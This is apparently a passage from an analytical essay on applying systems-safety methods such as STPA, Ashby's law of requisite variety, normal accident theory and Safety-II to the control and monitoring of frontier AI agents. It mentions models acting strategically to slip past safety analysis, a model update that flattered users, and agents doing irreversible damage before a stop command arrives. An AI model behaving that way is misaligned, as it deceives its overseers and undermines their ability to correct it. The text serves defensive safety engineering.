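STPA works better because the analyst starts from the hazardous state rather than its cause. An agent with excess permissions is a hazard whether it later misuses them by mistake or on purpose. Mylius applied the method to a possibly untrustworthy agent without changing the four steps. The last step is difficult because the analyst has to imagine how a hazard could arise, and a model acting strategically might find a way that the analyst had not thought of.

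Other industries have some experience with processes that anticipate their controllers, because people often do this. A contractor may tidy a building site before an inspection, which is one reason for surprise visits. Bank auditors and computer security engineers also assume that somebody may be trying to deceive them. When models behave strategically, developers may have more to learn from these fields than from chemical engineering.

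### Can a weaker controller constrain a stronger process?

People control many things that are more powerful or complicated than they are. A thermostat keeps a room warm without a model of the weather. Ashby, whose conditions for control Leveson adopted, showed that such control has a limit, known as the law of requisite variety. If a process can face *D* different disturbances and the controller has *R* different responses, there are at least *D / R* different outcomes, assuming that the same response to two different disturbances never gives the same outcome. With 12 disturbances and three responses, the controller can't reduce the outcomes to fewer than four. To guarantee a single safe outcome, it needs as many responses as there are disturbances.

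Giving the controller more responses can meet this condition, and so can reducing the number of things the process can do. If a developer removes an agent's internet access, the agent can no longer take any action that requires it, and nobody has to understand what the agent would have done online. Similarly, a system that can refuse a model's requests doesn't need to be cleverer than the model to work. So a less capable controller can constrain a more capable process if the constraint is simple and the controller can enforce it without judging the model's work.

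Reviewers can't check much of the work that developers want from AI unless they understand it. A reviewer who approves a complicated change to a security system, for example, has to know what the change does. Ashby's conditions also require a controller to have a model of the process, and a reviewer who can't follow the code doesn't have one. The developer can keep the agent to simple tasks, which wastes much of its ability, or use another AI system as the reviewer, which raises the question of whether that system understands the work. Simple limits can also contain mistakes, and a more capable model may be better at finding them.

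### Four views of why accidents happen

Safety researchers disagree about how much any of these methods can achieve. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed *normal accident theory* after the accident at Three Mile Island. He argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and are so tightly coupled that trouble in one part quickly spreads to others. Adding safety devices can make matters worse. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for extra safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that people should not build such systems if an accident would be catastrophic.

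Researchers of *high-reliability organisations* were more hopeful. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control, power grids and firefighting teams, which do dangerous work with few disasters. They attributed this safety record to four factors: agreement across the organisation that safety and performance are both priorities, a culture of reliability that combines central direction with local decisions, learning from accidents and near misses, and plenty of redundancy.

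*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) criticises both Perrow and the high-reliability researchers. The authors think Perrow was right about redundancy but too pessimistic, because engineers can also remove hazards, simplify designs and loosen the coupling. They argue that the organisations the high-reliability researchers studied had easier problems. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart, so there is time to correct a mistake, and an aircraft carrier in peacetime can postpone a landing exercise. These organisations also understood their technology almost completely. By contrast, at any time more than 3,000 of the space shuttle's about 4,000 most critical components were flying under waivers for problems that engineers had not fully resolved.

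Frontier AI is much more like the space shuttle than air traffic control, because developers release models whose behaviour they can't fully explain. Dulac and colleagues also object to defining high reliability by how often an organisation could have had a catastrophe but didn't. An AI developer could easily meet that definition by running a million agent sessions without a disaster, even if its safeguards were getting worse.

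Hollnagel, who devised FRAM, takes a fourth position, known as *Safety-II*. Traditional safety work tries to minimise the number of things that go wrong. Hollnagel wants organisations also to study why things usually go right, which is often because people adjust their work to conditions the rules don't cover. A developer that only tightened its rules might prevent the adjustments that had been keeping it safe. But the same adjustments can also cause drift, and everyday success looks much the same either way.

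These views lead to different advice when a developer is considering whether to add another AI monitor:

| View | Likely prediction for frontier AI | Likely advice on another monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accident theory | Serious accidents will happen despite good management | Be wary, because it adds interactions that nobody can foresee |
| High-reliability research | Well-run developers will have far fewer accidents | Add it, and make sure staff learn from what it finds |
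| Safety-II | Safety will depend on how staff adapt to agents each day | See how staff work now, and how the monitor would change that |
| Leveson's systems approach | Accidents will follow from missing constraints and feedback | Decide which constraint it would enforce, and consider a simpler design first |

Each view can explain past failures, so those failures don't settle the dispute. OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which made the model flatter users, is an example. Perrow could point to training changes that combined unexpectedly, and high-reliability researchers could point to testers whose doubts carried too little weight. Hollnagel could say the company had trusted a routine that usually worked, and Leveson could say the release process lacked a constraint on flattery. All four explanations are plausible, but someone could offer any of them without having predicted the failure.

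Leveson's approach is the most useful starting point for an engineer because it leads to specific changes. Perrow's warning still matters when those changes add machinery. For example, if a developer's agents and monitors all depended on one shutdown system, a fault in that system could disable the monitors along with the agents.

### What other tools can detect

Systems methods are one option among several, and each tool can detect things that the others miss:

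| Tool | What it can detect | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluations | Dangerous abilities, and bad behaviour that appears in tests | Slow approvals, unclear authority, behaviour that appears only outside tests |
| Quantitative risk models | Which steps contribute most to a known kind of harm | Kinds of harm with no accepted steps or past cases |
| Safety cases | Claims that lack evidence, gaps in an argument | Hazards that nobody included in the argument |
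| STPA, STECA and FRAM | Missing controls and feedback, delays, safeguards that weaken together | How capable a model is, and how likely a hazard is |

Quantitative models work best where there is plenty of experience. Carlucci and colleagues point to models of how criminals might use AI in cyberattacks. Analysts of these attacks have a standard catalogue of the steps attackers take and decades of data on real cases. Analysts of loss of control have neither, and tests of how inclined an AI model is to misbehave are still too immature to make up for the lack.

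Leveson (2026) goes further in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, arguing that standard probabilistic methods, like fault trees, rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete. That is a good reason not to rely on them alone. But a developer still has to decide how much to spend on each hazard, and even a rough estimate can improve that decision if people remember how uncertain it is.

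Safety cases and STPA complement each other, because a safety case requires evidence for each part of its argument and STPA identifies hazards that the argument has to cover. Mylius adds, citing the official review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan, that safety work should lead to action rather than paperwork. STPA could fail in the same way if a developer filed its STPA scenarios and changed nothing.

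Analysts can also combine the tools on a single problem, such as the stop command that comes too late. They can use a model evaluation to estimate how few actions an agent needs to do irreversible damage. With STPA, they can find that a queue and an approval procedure delay the command, then measure the delay from the company's logs. They can then argue in a safety case that staff will stop the agent in time. If the evaluation underestimates the agent, that argument will be wrong even if the analysts have found every delay.
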